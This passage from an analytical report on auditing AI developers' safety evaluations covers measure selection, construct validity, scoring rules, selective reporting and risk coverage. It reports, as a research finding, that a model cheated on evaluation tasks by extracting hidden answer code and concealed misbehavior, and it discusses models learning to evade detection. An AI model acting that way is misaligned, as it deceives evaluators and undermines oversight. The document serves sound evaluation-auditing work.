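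Early advice also has a drawback, because an auditor who accepted the quiz in March will find it awkward to reject it in September. XRB partly deals with this by making the governing body acknowledge that it is responsible for selecting the measures. The auditor may also evaluate the measures iteratively, and unforeseen events may make other measures more appropriate than the planned ones. For example, an AI developer might discover during testing that its model can do something nobody had planned to test for.

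### Why the board stopped using "suitable criteria"

XRB's 2019 version used the vocabulary of international assurance standards and required the auditor to evaluate whether the organization's "service performance criteria" were suitable, using the same five characteristics as ISAE 3000. It never became mandatory. The board deferred it first because of COVID and then because the Auditor-General, who is responsible for auditing public bodies, doubted that it suited the public sector.

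The Auditor-General's office found the term "service performance criteria" confusing. According to XRB, the office recommended using the language of PBE FRS 48, the standard many public bodies and charities follow when reporting service performance information. That standard calls for an appropriate and meaningful mix of performance measures and descriptions. The board wanted matching rules for the organization and its auditor, and a single standard for both public bodies and charities. It therefore replaced "suitable criteria" with "appropriate and meaningful" and "service performance criteria" with the three layers.

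Some commenters preferred the old terms, which they said auditors understood well. Others wanted a definition of the new phrase. The board declined to define it in the auditing standard because the phrase belongs to the reporting rules. It acknowledged that the old characteristics worked with any set of reporting rules, while the new phrase doesn't appear in the rules for the lowest of the four reporting tiers. The board thinks the way auditors work has not fundamentally changed.

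The 2017 draft and the standard wording in 2019 both left the auditor's view of the measures implicit in the opinion. In a later consultation, someone pointed out that the opinion didn't mention whether the information was appropriate and meaningful, although this was an important part of the audit. XRB agreed and added the phrase to its model opinion, so readers can now see that the auditor has judged the choice of measures. An AI audit report could easily include a similar statement about the choice of evaluations.

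In 2019, XRB's list of factors an auditor might consider included whether research had shown that the measures correlate well with what they are supposed to measure, which is close to asking about construct validity. The 2023 list also omits this factor, which would be useful for AI. An auditor could still raise the question under the test about users' needs.

### Applying the method to a safety report

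The steps carry over without much difficulty to the developer that relies on a biology quiz for its claim about novices and weapons.

| Step | Water supplier | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the aspect | Is safe drinking water an important thing to report? | Is help with biological weapons an important risk to report? |
| Assess the measure | Does the percentage of safe water show how well the supplier did? | Does a quiz score show how much a novice could get from the model? |
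| Assess the method | Are the definition of "safe" and the sampling sound? | Are the questions, the treatment of refusals, the elicitation and the threshold sound? |
| Check the result | Do laboratory records support the figure? | Do the transcripts support 62 out of 200? |
| Look for omissions | Did the supplier leave out a known source of contamination? | Did the developer leave out practical troubleshooting or another serious risk? |
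| Form the opinion | Modify it if any problem is material | Modify it if any problem is material |

An auditor using this approach would probably accept the aspect, since governments care about biological weapons, but would object to the quiz as a measure and to any marking method that hid the 80 refusals. Either could be a misstatement even though the count of 62 is correct. If the auditor concluded that no one could use the quiz to assess the claim, they could issue an adverse opinion like the one in the board's model report.

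Checking the developer's claims against the rest of the audit would also be useful. If the developer says its testers spent 500 hours trying to get dangerous answers out of the model, their timesheets and the company's computing bills should be consistent with that. The auditor would need access to much more than the evaluation results.

This approach is hard to apply to AI because AI has no equivalent of PBE FRS 48. When a New Zealand auditor finds a measure inappropriate, the auditor formally objects that the report doesn't comply with the reporting framework. An AI developer's auditor could appeal only to professional judgment or to the developer's own policy.

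This gap may be smaller than it looks. *Performance Reporting in New Zealand*, a presentation published by the British government's Financial Reporting Advisory Board (FRAB), summarizes how organizations select measures under PBE FRS 48. They must apply general qualities such as relevance, faithful representation, comparability and verifiability, consider materiality, and weigh cost against benefit. These qualities don't specify particular measures, such as the number of unsafe samples a water supplier finds. A framework for AI could be equally general, so someone could write a first version without settling which biology tests are best.

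General qualities are enough in New Zealand because the auditor can usually find out what the organization is for. XRB points auditors to founding documents, charters, statements of intent and funding agreements. A water supplier clearly exists to supply safe water, so the relevant measures are fairly clear. An AI developer's founding documents, however, may give its purpose as building useful products or making money. Preventing biological weapons is not a core purpose in that sense, so an auditor who applied the third test literally could treat the risk of such weapons as a side issue.

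Auditors of AI safety evaluations could use the developer's safety claim in place of a purpose and ask whether each evaluation contributes significantly to supporting it. But the developer writes the claim and can weaken it to suit the evaluation. If a quiz on textbook biology doesn't support "this model can't help novices make biological weapons", the developer can instead claim that "this model has limited knowledge of textbook biology", which the quiz does support. A council that supplies water can't redefine its purpose in this way. A regulator could stop developers from weakening their claims by specifying which ones they have to support before release.

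Consistency from year to year is also harder for AI developers. A council can test for the same bacteria every year, and the result will mean much the same thing. But if a developer's next model has seen the quiz questions in training, a higher score may reflect memory rather than greater ability. The developer would then have to replace the questions, and the auditor would have to decide whether the old and new scores are comparable.

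The most important difference is between past performance and future risk. The statement that 100 percent of the water was safe is about water that people have already drunk, while the developer's claim is about what novices might manage to do with a model that hasn't been released. An auditor can check the score against the transcripts, but there is no record yet of what novices did with the model. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on whether the quiz predicts what novices could do, and the New Zealand standard gives auditors the least help with that question.

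## Does the evaluation measure the claimed risk?

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains that the idea comes from psychological testing. Psychologists could not inspect someone's personality directly and compare it with a test score, so they looked for indirect ways to judge whether a personality test was any good. They called the thing they wanted to measure a construct. In the quiz case, the construct is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

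Construct validity has several parts. One is content validity, the degree to which the tasks cover all the important aspects of the construct. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those from tests of different constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls convergent and discriminant validity the core of Cronbach and Meehl's original 1955 account of construct validity.

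External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. A trial might accurately measure how much a model helps students over eight weeks and still be a poor guide to what a determined person could do with the same model in a year. Results can also go out of date. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hate speech, whose forms and targets change while the test set stays the same.

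*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark (a standard set of test items with a scoring rule) can produce the same score every time while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover.

### The links between a claim and a threshold

An evaluation can go wrong in several places, so an auditor needs to check each step between the claim and the pass mark. For the biology quiz, the steps look like this:

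| Link | What the developer has to establish | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What "serious help" means, and compared with what | A written definition that names the user, the kind of help and the alternative, such as a search engine |
| Threat model | Who could cause the harm, and by which steps | Review by outside specialists, and records of past attempts |
| Capability or behavior | What a model would have to do to help at each step | Studies of where novices get stuck |
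| Test task | That the 200 questions draw on those abilities | Specialists' review of the questions, and agreement with laboratory results |
| Elicitation | That testers brought out what a real user could | Results with different prompts, with search tools and without refusals |
| Scoring rule | That a mark of "wrong" means the model was unable to answer | A second marker, and a reading of the failed answers |
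| Threshold | That models below 50 percent can't give serious help | Laboratory results for models on both sides of the line |

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) uses a simpler division from measurement research. The data are the marked answers, the claim is what someone concludes from them, and the warrant is the assumption that connects the two. The developer's warrant is that any model able to give a novice serious help would score at least 50 percent. Each link in the table is a place where that assumption could be false.

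### The arithmetic of a weak test

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous. An auditor who knows nothing else about one of these models would put the chance that it is dangerous at 20 percent. All 1,000 then take a test that 95 percent of the safe models pass. A pass is more reassuring if fewer of the dangerous models also pass.

| | Weak test: 60 percent of dangerous models pass | Strong test: 10 percent of dangerous models pass |
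|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 120 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Safe models that pass | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| All models that pass | 880 | 780 |
| Chance that a passing model is dangerous | 120/880 = 13.6 percent | 20/780 = 2.6 percent |

If a model passes the test, the chance that it is dangerous is *da* / (*da* + (1 − *d*)*s*), where *d* is the chance that it is dangerous before the test, *a* is the share of dangerous models that pass, and *s* is the share of safe models that pass.

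Perfect execution does not close the gap between 13.6 and 2.6 percent. An auditor could confirm every answer, log and date for the weak test, and a model that passed it would still have a 13.6 percent chance of being dangerous. The auditor also has to check execution, because carelessness could raise that chance.

Adding more weak tests, such as biology quizzes, helps less than one might expect because their results wouldn't be independent. A dangerous model that is poor at textbook facts but good at fixing failed experiments would probably pass all five of a set of five quizzes. If the results were independent, five passes would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2.5 percent, roughly what the strong test achieves alone.

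All these inputs are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. Estimating the 60 percent would require a set of models already known to be dangerous, and experts could disagree for years about the 20 percent. An auditor can still use part of the calculation, because a pass on the weak test cuts the odds of danger by a little over a third, and a pass on the strong test cuts them by about nine tenths, whatever the starting figure. It therefore makes sense to ask the developer how a dangerous model might pass the test and what the developer has done to make that unlikely.

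### From the claim to a capability

The claim "this model cannot help a novice" is too vague to test, because almost any source of information helps a little. It needs to specify what the model is being compared with. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a dispute about models that score in the top 1 percent on Biology Olympiad questions. Some people take these scores as a warning that such models could soon teach terrorists, while others reply that the tests measure only how well a model repeats what anyone could have found on Google. The two sides could agree on the scores and still disagree about the danger, because only the second considers what the model adds to a search engine.

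The threat model determines which abilities matter. An AI model that explains a protocol perfectly may be of little use to someone who can't keep cells alive or get into a laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends that policymakers push for more precise accounts of how AI adds to the risk of physical harm, and for tests with clear controls and realistic conditions.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by the research organization Epoch AI in June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed what eight developers had disclosed about their tests for biological risk. They found that the tests barely covered two obstacles that skeptics consider decisive, hands-on skill and access to equipment. They weren't sure the skeptics were right, because expert virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles, and quite a lot of people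 already have access to laboratories. An auditor doesn't have to settle this dispute, but if a developer argues that its model is safe because novices lack hands-on skill, the auditor should ask for evidence about that skill, and a quiz can't provide it.

In the developer's favor, Ho and Berg also think poor performance on biology benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good performance is highly ambiguous. This is reasonable if the tested knowledge is necessary for helping a novice but not sufficient. For example, a model that doesn't know basic virology probably can't guide someone through making a virus, but knowing it may not be enough. On this view, a score of 31 percent is some evidence that the model adds little risk, though much weaker evidence if the low score comes from the 80 refusals or the lack of a search tool.

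Overall, they concluded that the published evaluations did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, since the same evaluations couldn't rule the danger out.

### Whether the task draws on the capability

An evaluation can target the right capability and still measure it poorly. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading research conferences. About 78 percent of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53 percent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Two reviewers of the same article agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are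 somewhat uncertain. The review also excluded tests that companies develop without peer review, which include many of the tests an auditor would see.

One of their examples shows how a benchmark can mislead even when its problems and marking are sound. Some mathematics benchmarks reuse problems from an exam that students take without a calculator. The exam therefore uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on these problems wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

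Ho and Berg found similar differences among biology tests. Many questions in the WMDP benchmark resemble a science quiz. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find errors inserted into published laboratory instructions, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative, because its questions cover practical problems whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22 percent on questions in their own specialties. An auditor who sees "biology benchmark" in a system card therefore has to find out which test was used.

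Safety benchmarks also face the problem that harm usually depends on context. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 68 percent used exchanges in which the model answers a single message. If a developer claims that its model won't encourage self-harm, a test made of single questions doesn't cover a user who reveals a problem gradually over an hour. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indications of trends, not precise measurements.

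Researchers can also check a test's validity from the scores alone. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked them quite differently. Two benchmarks can define bias, for example, in different but reasonable ways, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either is bad. But a developer that reports one of them as its measure of bias should say which definition it means.

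BBQ-accuracy is supposed to measure bias, and according to Desai and colleagues it is often the only bias benchmark that companies report with new commercial models. But it ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. A developer could therefore improve a model's BBQ-accuracy score by making the model better at reasoning, without making it less biased.

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, includes four datasets that might measure how consistently models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, models passed 92 to 94 percent of the time on average, so scores barely differed between models. Stewart and colleagues therefore examined only HarmBench, where the average was 67 percent and scores still varied enough to analyze.

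The researchers tested whether a single underlying tendency to refuse could explain which of 398 HarmBench items each of 81 AI models passed. They fitted statistical models to most of the results and used them to predict the rest. The best statistical model with a single tendency had a prediction error of 0.322. One with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text had an error of 0.258. The HarmBench score therefore seems to add together several different behaviors.

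Suppose two models each pass 300 of HarmBench's 400 original items. One fails all 100 copyright items, such as requests for song lyrics, and refuses every other request. The other passes the copyright items but complies with 100 requests involving weapons, crime or harassment. Both score 75 percent, so a developer could not use that score to support a claim about weapons.

Companies may already know that public benchmarks have these limits. Li and colleagues interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks, and those working in industry said they didn't use published benchmarks for their safety decisions. They relied on internal tests, user logs and feedback, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Five people are too few to represent the industry, but an auditor could easily ask a developer whether it uses the benchmarks in its system card to make safety decisions.

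### A laboratory trial beside the quizzes

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices is to test novices with and without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, randomly assigning 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modeled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with harmless materials and received no instruction beyond safety and basic AI training.

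The researchers chose the models because they did well on biology benchmarks, including ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test, and ran them without the usual safety filters. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the group without, a difference well within what chance could produce. Anyone who took the benchmark scores as a measure of help to novices would have expected a large effect.

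So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so this result doesn't prove that the models were no help. If access to AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and had a higher success rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

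Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmarks and laboratory results, and think both could be true. An auditor would treat them differently. The benchmarks may overstate how useful a model is to novices, because experts wrote the questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. That would be a problem with the test task. The participants also may not have used the models as well as they could have. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to analyze. That would be a problem with elicitation, and a more skilled user might get more help than the trial suggests.

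The right level of elicitation depends on the claim. If the developer claims that a typical novice gets little help, ordinary participants with four hours of AI training are suitable. If it claims that *no* novice can get serious help, the testers need to look for the most effective user they can find rather than rely on the trial's average. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also gave people a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker might lack. Its models date from mid-2025, so it can't support a claim about a model released in late 2026 without some argument that the newer one is no more helpful.

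The trial is of limited use for judging the quiz's threshold. The researchers picked models with high benchmark scores, so they could show only that a high score needn't mean a great deal of help. The developer, however, assumes that a model scoring below 50 percent can't help. Testing that assumption would take a trial with models that score below 50 percent as well as models that score above it.

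SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* treats trials with real laboratory work as the strongest evidence of AI-enabled biological risk, and argues that evaluations are still important as weaker evidence. That seems right, because a developer can run a quiz in an afternoon but can't delay every new version for an eight-week experiment. It could run trials occasionally to check whether its quicker tests are still predictive.

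### How scoring changes the result

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

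METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same runs and an auditor of execution could verify each one.

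None of these scoring rules is right for every claim. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so marking the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success overstates the model's engineering skill if the shortcut was the only way it could finish. Leaving it out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, and METR lost all its data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The standard rule may be suitable if a developer claims that its model can't do a month of honest software work. But if the developer claims that the model can't get around restrictions, the cheating is evidence against that claim, and scoring it as zero hides that evidence from the auditor.

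METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's risk policy. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An auditor reviewing the conclusion would therefore have to examine mainly those scores and that trend, not the time horizon.

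Automatic marking can also fail when nobody cheats. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to track progress. A model passes a problem if its code passes a hidden set of tests. OpenAI put the set together in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each candidate problem. Two years later, it audited 138 of the problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of these problems and that 59.4 percent had serious flaws.

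In about a third of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so many correct solutions failed. In almost a fifth, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description never mentioned. The auditors picked problems that models found hard, so the 59.4 percent rate doesn't apply to the whole set. But even if all the other problems are sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16 percent, are flawed.

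These flaws make a model look less capable than it is, which is dangerous if the developer claims that its model lacks some ability. OpenAI also found an error that makes models look more capable than they are. All the frontier models it checked had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The score doesn't show which error is larger for a given model, and running the benchmark again would produce much the same score.

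OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The company's later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. An auditor therefore can't accept a benchmark just because experts once checked it or the developer recommends it. With fairly little effort, an auditor can read a sample of failed answers to find out whether the model or the test was at fault.

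Human markers may disagree about what counts as harm. A developer of a mental health benchmark told Li and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree, and that his team needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of marking to reach acceptable consistency. Benchmark makers often exclude borderline cases on which markers disagree. This makes the marking more consistent, but it can also remove the cases in which a model is most likely to do harm unnoticed, so an auditor should ask to see the excluded cases.

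### Whether the threshold means anything

Developers often don't publish their reasons for choosing a threshold. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. The company ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire biological weapons, and it set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25 percent, so the threshold would be 125 percent. If the maximum score was 100 percent, no result could have crossed it. The card didn't give the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether this was a mistake, but an auditor with access to the marking guide could find out in minutes.

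A threshold can also leave out how often a situation arises. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate speech, so both rates would pass a 95 percent threshold. Yu and colleagues combined these rates with how often such requests appeared in a large collection of real conversations. They estimated that about 1 in 100,000 queries would be an unrefused self-harm request and about 7 would be unrefused requests involving hate speech. These estimates are rough and don't account for the severity of each kind of harm. Still, the same refusal rate can correspond to very different amounts of exposure, so a threshold on refusals alone can't support a claim about how much harm users will encounter.

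When a score is close to the 50 percent threshold, chance can determine which side it falls on. If the 200 quiz questions are a random sample from a larger pool, a score of 31 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is still well below the threshold. With refusals excluded, the score is 52 percent and the range is about 43 to 61 percent, so the model could be on either side. Only 16 percent of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

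A threshold can change for legitimate reasons. After the laboratory trial ended, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They did so because the materials they had supplied made the higher amount hard to reach, and they made the change before they knew which participants had used AI. A virologist would have to judge whether the new figure still represents success.

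### Risks that have no accepted measure

Some people would object that the science can't support this kind of audit. There is no accepted measure of how likely a model is to deceive its developers, for example, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to a novice is "meaningful". A benchmark developer interviewed by Li and colleagues called safety "definitely a subjective thing". If specialists can't agree on the right test, an auditor who rejects a company's choice of evaluation may just be replacing the company's opinion with their own.

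In METR's report, GPT-5.6 Sol showed some fairly obvious bad behavior, including cheating and concealing misbehavior. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. If future models showed much less bad behavior, METR might become more concerned, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. The share of dangerous models that pass could then rise toward the share of safe models that pass. If the two shares were equal, a pass would leave the chance of danger at the 20 percent in the earlier example. METR considers it impossible to rule out such evasion with ordinary testing before release, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

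The objection is right that an auditor often can't name the right test, but the auditor can still see when a developer's claim is stronger than its evidence. Suppose a developer cites the laboratory trial and announces that language models give novices no help with virology. The trial's published range includes the possibility that AI more than doubles the success rate on a typical task, so an auditor can reject that claim using only the published numbers. The developer could accurately say instead that mid-2025 models produced no detectable increase in the number of novices who completed the core tasks.

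Bean and colleagues reason similarly about GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematics problems. They find it generally valid for measuring performance on grade school mathematics, but ask for greater clarity when people extend the interpretation to logical reasoning in general. This judgment doesn't require an accepted measure of logical reasoning.

This reply works best when the gap is large. It helps less when a developer has several decent tests, a plausible threat model and a carefully worded claim, and two competent auditors disagree about whether the evidence is enough. Rejecting a claim also doesn't show that the model is dangerous. If a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous before testing, it is still probably safe after passing a weak test.

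The right response to a rejection depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model posed the risk, although it had not shown that the risk was present. A developer that follows this rule can act on an auditor's finding that the evidence is too weak, even if nobody yet knows how to produce better evidence.

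## Are important risks or results left out?

A system card can mislead even if every evaluation in it is valid, because the developer may not have tested the most serious risk or may have left out the tests that went badly. Coverage is how fully a set of evaluations addresses the material ways a risk could arise. The auditor has to think of untested risks independently because there are no records of them, whereas unreported results usually leave traces in the company's files.

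### Making an independent list of risks

An auditor should write down the risks before reading the developer's list, because reading the list first makes omissions harder to notice. The four groups of risk that Brundage and colleagues propose are a reasonable start, and incident reports, specialists and other developers' system cards can supply more. The auditor then breaks each risk into pathways, meaning the different ways it could lead to harm, and looks for an evaluation of each pathway.

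The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a similar check in its report on third-party assessments. Reviewers look for missing test categories, workflows and levels of user skill. For example, they might find that a developer tested factual knowledge but not multi-step planning.

Suppose the developer with the biology quiz now claims that its model gives *nobody* serious help with biological weapons. The auditor's comparison might begin like this:

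| How the harm could arise | Developer's evaluation | Developer's reason for the gap | What the auditor might ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice lacks textbook knowledge | The 200-question quiz | No gap | Is the quiz valid? |
| A novice can't fix a failed experiment | None | A laboratory trial takes too long | Would a written troubleshooting test do for now? |
| A trained biologist uses the model to save time | None | The threat model covers only novices | Why does the claim say "nobody"? |
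| Someone asks in a language other than English | None | The testers ran out of time | Does the model refuse as reliably in other languages? |
| Someone steals the model and removes its safeguards | None | The security team deals with theft | What did the security team test? |

Some of these reasons are better than others. The security team may well have tested its defenses, and if it has, the auditor only needs to see the results. But a threat model limited to novices can't support a claim about everyone, so the developer has to test with biologists or narrow the claim.

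The auditor has to consider how likely and how harmful each untested pathway is, rather than just count the pathways tested. A developer could test nine pathways out of ten and still leave out the one that an attacker would find easiest.

Outside assessments can also have gaps. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note that external assurance still largely leaves out the risks from a company's own use of its models before release. They propose that auditors inside the company plan their audits around its risks instead of rotating through its departments. Laws can also set too narrow a scope. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to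 change employers' behavior much.

### Comparing the report with internal records

An auditor can check that a published score is accurate by tracing it back to its log. To find results that were left out, the auditor has to start with the logs and check whether each result appears in the report.

Suppose a developer's test plan lists 14 evaluations. Its computing records show that testers ran 12, including one that wasn't in the plan, and its system card reports eight. The developer therefore skipped three planned evaluations and left out the results of four of the 12 it ran. The auditor should ask the developer to explain all seven omissions and the unplanned test, which someone may have added after a bad result.

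A test may have been left out for an innocent reason. It may have a bug, duplicate another test or contain information too dangerous to publish. But the auditor should check when that reason first came up. If an engineer reported a bug before anyone saw the score, the explanation is fairly convincing. If the team looked for bugs only after the model crossed the threshold, the auditor should ask whether they looked as hard for bugs in the tests that went well.

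Records that the testing team can't edit, such as computing bills and invoices from outside evaluators, can help auditors find omitted tests. Gomez and colleagues also list staff interviews and incident records among the sources that internal auditors could use. Interviews may uncover tests that an engineer remembers but nobody wrote down.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, reviewers of safety arguments commonly find that developers use supportive data selectively and dismiss contradictory findings. They also find that developers treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. An auditor using New Zealand's rules would treat a material omission as a misstatement.

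### The arithmetic of selective reporting

Suppose a dangerous model takes ten independent tests, each with a 10 percent chance of missing the danger. The chance that all ten detect it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one misses it is about 65 percent. If the developer publishes only a result that missed the danger, readers will be wrongly reassured, even though the result is genuine and the test is good.

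In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, and 10 percent of those passed the strong test, as did 95 percent of the safe models. Suppose the developer runs several independent tests of this quality and publishes one that the model passed, if there is one.

| Tests run | Chance that a dangerous model passes at least one | Chance that a model with one published pass is dangerous |
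|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 3 | 27 percent | 6.3 percent |
| 5 | 41 percent | 9.3 percent |
| 10 | 65 percent | 14.0 percent |
| 20 | 88 percent | 18.0 percent |

With ten tests, about 130 of the 200 dangerous models pass at least one, as do nearly all of the 800 safe models. A model with a published pass therefore has a 130/930, or 14 percent, chance of being dangerous. This is slightly worse than a single result from the weak test in the earlier example. A reader who sees one published pass can't tell which row of the table applies, so the auditor has to find out how many tests the developer ran. If the auditor finds nine failures alongside the one pass, the model is almost certainly dangerous.

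Real tests usually share weaknesses, as the five biology quizzes did, so they aren't independent. Suppose all ten tests miss the same 5 percent of dangerous models, perhaps because those models refuse to answer and the marking scheme counts refusals as inability. If each test's overall error rate is still 10 percent, it must also miss about 5.3 percent of the remaining dangerous models. The chance that at least one test misses a given dangerous model then falls from 65 percent to about 45 percent, so a developer that reports selectively is less likely to have a falsely reassuring result to report.

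However, a full set of passes is much less reassuring when the tests share a weakness. If the tests were independent, a dangerous model would pass all ten about once in 10 billion times, but with the shared weakness it does so about 5 percent of the time. An auditor therefore needs to know both how many tests the developer ran and what they have in common.

The same selection can happen within a single test if the developer tries several prompts, settings or versions of the model and reports only some of the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 states that the company's final assessment of capabilities included the scores that any version of the model achieved during training. This is cautious for a test of dangerous abilities, but it would be misleading for a test of how often the model refuses harmful requests, where a high score suggests the model is safer.

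### What developers' reports disclose

The STREAM reporting standard would make some of these omissions visible. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who present it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies to develop it. Its 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks on chemical and biological risks fall into six groups: the threat, how the test was built and marked, elicitation, the model's results, results for comparison, and interpretation. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing otherwise.

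Several criteria make selective reporting harder. The developer must state how many times it ran the evaluation and, if it used only some of the questions, how it chose them. It must report results under other important test conditions or say that it didn't try any, which McCaslin and colleagues hope will discourage cherry-picking. It must also say whether it set its thresholds before or after the test, and what findings would prove its conclusions wrong. Developers can withhold sensitive details from the public if an independent party sees them and attests to them in the report.

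Three of the people behind STREAM, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), later applied it to three reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria. Seven were not met by any report, even partly, and each of the other 16 was at least partly met by at least one. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. For any single evaluation, the o3 and Opus 4 reports met no more than 11 applicable criteria even partly, and the Gemini report no more than five.

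The researchers chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so the sample probably makes the industry look better than it is. But the companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed. The grading involved some judgment, although the researchers discussed their disagreements and invited the companies to respond.

One of their examples shows how a different test condition can change how two models compare. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that asks for one correct answer. When SecureBio, which made the test, asked for all the correct answers instead, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, an improvement that the easier version had hidden. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored the instructions, but an auditor would still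 want to see both results.

STREAM can't detect an evaluation that the developer left out entirely. It grades each reported evaluation separately, from a single document, and doesn't assess whether the evaluations are any good. A developer could run ten tests, publish one and get full marks for that one. The standard also excludes red-teaming and trials with human participants.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the public documents that describe AI models, and found that technical topics appeared in over 90 percent of them, while topics critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. When a topic is missing, the developer may not have tested for it or may not have published the results. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports that companies' system cards are very hard to compare because they use different sections, metrics and risk categories. *Evaluating Human-AI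 Safety* (2026) describes the same problem in studies of how much AI helps people do harm, where companies use different tasks and criteria.

A second version of STREAM doesn't seem to have appeared yet. The closest successor may be the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), which aims to develop methods and reporting practices for comparing biological evaluations across organizations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is more automated and combines information on 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. A tool like this can show which details are missing from published results, but it can't find results that a company never published.

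### Committing to evaluations in advance

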